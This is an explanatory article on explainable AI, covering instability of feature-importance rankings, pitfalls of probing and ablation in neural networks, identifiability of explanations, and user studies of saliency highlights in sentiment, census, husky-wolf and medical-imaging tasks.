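Suppose two features are strongly correlated, and one trained model relies more on the first while another relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. This is the full proof, and it has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, along with about 300 supporting results.

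The theorem's practical importance depends on how often retrained models reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, annual income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, and each can rank first in about half of 20 retrained models. A lender could then report a different main reason for its refusals after retraining the same kind of model on the same data.

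Their remedy is to average the importance scores over many retrained models and to report a tie when the features are interchangeable. With at least 25 models, the order reverses less than 1% of the time. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a prediction task, but not an applicant who wants to know why one particular model refused a loan. If that model relied on income, a local explanation that gives income as the reason is correct, even if the next model would rely on debt.

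SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the paper is also wrong to describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties can't coexist. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the scores that such methods produce.

### Looking inside the network

Some of the ambiguity comes from treating the model as a black box. Anyone who reads the code can tell the four-line sentiment program from the one that looks up all three phrases, even though their outputs never differ. Examining a neural network's internal computation, however, may not settle what its reasons are.

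Like the scrambled-weight tests of saliency maps, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a method can produce a convincing result without a mechanism behind it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences better than chance, although BERT had learned nothing.

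Better statistics can prevent some of these errors. The paper considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and it distinguishes two causes of this problem.

The first is underspecification, which occurs when there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as importance scores and probes. The suggested remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by requiring explanations to be simple.

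The second is overdetermination, when a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects experiments that switch off parts of a network. If two pathways can each produce the answer, switching off only one changes nothing, just as deleting one of two sufficient words leaves a prediction unchanged. Allowing fewer explanations doesn't help much, because the network really does contain more than one sufficient mechanism. Researchers need more varied interventions, such as switching off both pathways or replacing the activity in one with that from a different input.

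Lee and colleagues also note that changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by studying a model's activity on chat conversations, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

### A question with one answer

None of this means that every explanation is as good as any other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers declare three things before they explain a model: the queries that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure error. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

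```
L(e) = average over queries q of  D( true answer to q, answer that e gives to q )
```

If exactly one candidate explanation e has the lowest error under the measure D, the question has one answer, and statisticians call it identifiable.

Review 2 shows how this works. Let the acceptable explanations be a constant plus one score per word, and let the error be the squared difference from the program's output. Only the queries vary:

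| Queries | Best scores for "very", "good", "nice" |
|---|---|
| The output with all three words and with none | Any three scores that add up to 0.9 |
| The output with all three words and with each one deleted | 0.20, 0.20, 0 |
| The output for all eight combinations, equally weighted | 0.125, 0.425, 0.375 |

The first set of queries allows infinitely many answers, because completeness fixes only the total. Each of the other sets has a single best answer, which matches leave-one-out in the second row and LIME with equal weights in the third. Someone who disputes the 0.375 for "nice" has either miscalculated or wants to use different queries.

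A unique answer can still be inaccurate. The scores in the second row give exact answers to their queries, but those in the third are typically off by about 0.175. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report the remaining error and, when several explanations fit equally well, report all of them. On this view, Camburu and colleagues' two correct answers for Review 2 don't conflict, because Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets belong to different tasks.

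A researcher could still choose the task that makes a favourite explanation win. The paper acknowledges this and proposes only that researchers state their choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. If some explanation fits every query perfectly, removing queries cannot turn a tie into a unique answer, because every explanation that fits the longer list also fits the shorter one.

Some researchers object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever anyone asks about it. Even if they are right, they need evidence that identifies that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations sometimes helps, but in a 2025 study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that the same small network can have many incompatible explanations that are all faithful and as small as possible.

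## What people conclude from highlights

Someone who has specified the question precisely knows what a highlight claims, but most readers see only the coloured words. Suppose a website highlights "very good" in Review 2, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", next to the program's score of 0.9. A reader could take this in at least three ways:

- **The phrase caused the score.** This is correct, although a reader might expect the score to fall further than 0.7 without it.
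- **The phrase justifies the score.** This is a judgement about the review, and it would be just as reasonable if the program had never checked for the phrase.
- **The program understood the phrase as praise.** This is false. The program only checks whether the words are there, so it would also give 0.9 to "The movie was not very good".

The highlight doesn't show which of these interpretations to believe, so people tend to assume a human-like purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution.

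### How people read the colours

People don't always understand even that a darker word mattered more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so the colour was their only evidence of the answer.

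Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people partly reported which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. A reader like this would discount a faithful highlight on an odd feature, such as the source tag in the horse photographs.

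The effect of word length appeared again among 25 German speakers who rated words in a fact-checking task and among 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts. The effect of positive and negative words is less certain because it was not significant with integrated gradients.

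Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. Bar charts, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours in advance removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of length in a new way. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

Researchers use three different outcomes to judge whether highlights help people: liking or trusting the explanation, predicting the model's output more accurately, and making better decisions. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

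People's opinions of explanations are the easiest thing to measure. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five saliency maps, and most found them of limited diagnostic value. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people about explaining language models, and 73% were dissatisfied with current methods. Neither study tested whether people did better with the explanations than without them.

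A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations make this easier, using 32 undergraduates and 2,166 responses. The models classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, and predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. There were two tests:

1. **Forward simulation.** Participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied the same 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
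2. **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then did it again with an explanation of the original output.

Half the model's outputs in the tests were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by simply giving the correct label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with both tests combined:

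| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Several kinds combined | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, and it was one of ten comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The margins of error are wide, so the results don't rule out a useful gain on text. The small changes on text are still discouraging, because participants had practised by the second round, which should have helped them.

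Anchors look worse here than in their inventors' earlier user study. Hase and Bansal required people to make a prediction for every input, whereas a test that lets people skip inputs favours explanations that cover only a few cases.

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. They replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. After participants saw an explanation, only 7 of their 13 responses predicted this change. The anchor explanation identified "bittersweet" as sufficient, meaning that the output would probably stay positive as long as that word remained. It didn't show which words were necessary, so participants couldn't use it to predict the effect of replacing them.

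Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8, despite its small effect there. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. A developer who chooses the method users prefer may therefore not choose the one that helps them most.

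### Exposing a bad model

The best-known success of highlights is Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again:

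| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. Both mistakes already pointed to snow, which is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf, and nearly half the students had suspected it before seeing any explanation. There was also no control group, so some students might have changed their minds from looking at the pictures again.

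Two larger experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues used the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The researchers trained a second version on data with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts not used in training (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowdworkers without machine learning expertise compared highlights from both versions and were good at choosing the one that would work better in practice. They did well even when the highlights came from a simpler method than LIME, so the benefit was not specific to LIME.

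In the other experiment, crowdworkers marked which highlighted words the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes of work in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the websites.

In all three experiments, the misleading feature was visible and people could recognise it as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which people don't know what to look for. Their 200 participants judged models that identified dog breeds, and about half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some models relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted in the training pictures. The researchers warned one group about such signals but not the other. Participants rated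 from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

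Concept scores show how strongly a concept chosen by the researchers, such as stripes, affects the output. Adebayo and colleagues found that these were the only explanations that led people to reject the flawed model, and only after a warning.

That may be slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad, since people who saw its maps rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one. But a one-point difference isn't strong evidence, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model a point higher.

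Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps without participants. In one test, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands and relied on a hospital tag. The maps marked the tag when an X-ray had one, but a developer who looks only at X-rays without tags won't see this. The maps also tended to mark the tag for a network that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag is a reason to test the model but doesn't prove a fault. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on a blurred background.

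*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may reveal unknown signals. Even if the maps contain the necessary information, people still have to notice it.

### Decisions about medical images

Many of the experiments on whether highlights improve decisions come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies used heatmaps or similar importance scores. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions.

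The count for decisions is less favourable than it looks, because it includes studies in which the benefit came mainly from the AI's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons judging brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the prediction, and 88.5% accurate with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the maps prompted were for the worse.

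Other careful studies in the review were no more encouraging. During routine work in an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays but didn't change their diagnoses. In a study of breast cancer with 28 clinicians, adding maps of the tumour's location made decisions less accurate than showing the AI's output in its simplest form. An experiment with 92 radiologists found that heatmaps did not stop them from relying on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had drawn these heatmaps by hand, so a better algorithm for computing importance scores would not necessarily have helped.

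Among recent experiments, the strongest result in favour of highlights comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to look for the disease in photographs of the eye. They used 60 photographs for each kind of support, chosen so that the model was right about 75% of them. The model highlighted suspicious spots with up to 12 boxes.

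| Support | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild cases | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

The boxes made the doctors about a quarter faster, a statistically significant effect. Accuracy was also higher than with the prediction alone, but not significantly, even for mild cases. Three of the six doctors were also authors of the paper, so the result needs repeating with independent doctors.

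*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger improvement, with three radiologists going from 96.7% to 99.9% when given Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they had already read the same scans once without heatmaps, so they might have done better the second time anyway. The heatmaps may also have revealed what the model had predicted.

Highlights have helped most when people needed to know where to look and could judge what was there without knowing how the model worked. For example, an ophthalmologist can check a highlighted box for a tiny haemorrhage, and a student can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. Highlights have been much less useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction when the highlighted region looks reasonable.

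### Why better decisions don't show that a highlight is faithful

Even a clear improvement in decisions would not show that the highlights were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Suppose it labels reviews positive or negative and is right 80% of the time. A reader who accepts the label when words are highlighted, and reverses it when punctuation is, will be right every time.

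How sensible the random words look can be a useful signal of whether the answer is right, even if the link is imperfect. Suppose the highlight looks sensible for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The same reader is then right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of cases, compared with 80% for the system alone.

A badly designed simulatability test has the same weakness. Someone who can tell whether a review is positive could predict the invented system's output by reversing their own judgement whenever the system highlights punctuation. Hase and Bansal's forward test prevents this because participants never see explanations for the inputs they are tested on.

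A highlight can also be faithful without improving decisions. The eye-disease model scores small patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores, so the boxes show which patches contributed most to its prediction. But adding the boxes to the prediction didn't significantly improve the doctors' accuracy.

Doctors are most likely to find a heatmap convincing when it marks the disease. According to *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), people read a map that lights up a tumour in a mammogram as evidence that the classifier's score rests on the cancer, but the classifier may be relying on something else. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormality for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked a single point themselves hit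 the abnormality 88.8% of the time. When the bright spot is in the wrong place, the doctor can't tell whether the map is wrong or correctly shows a network using the wrong part of the image.
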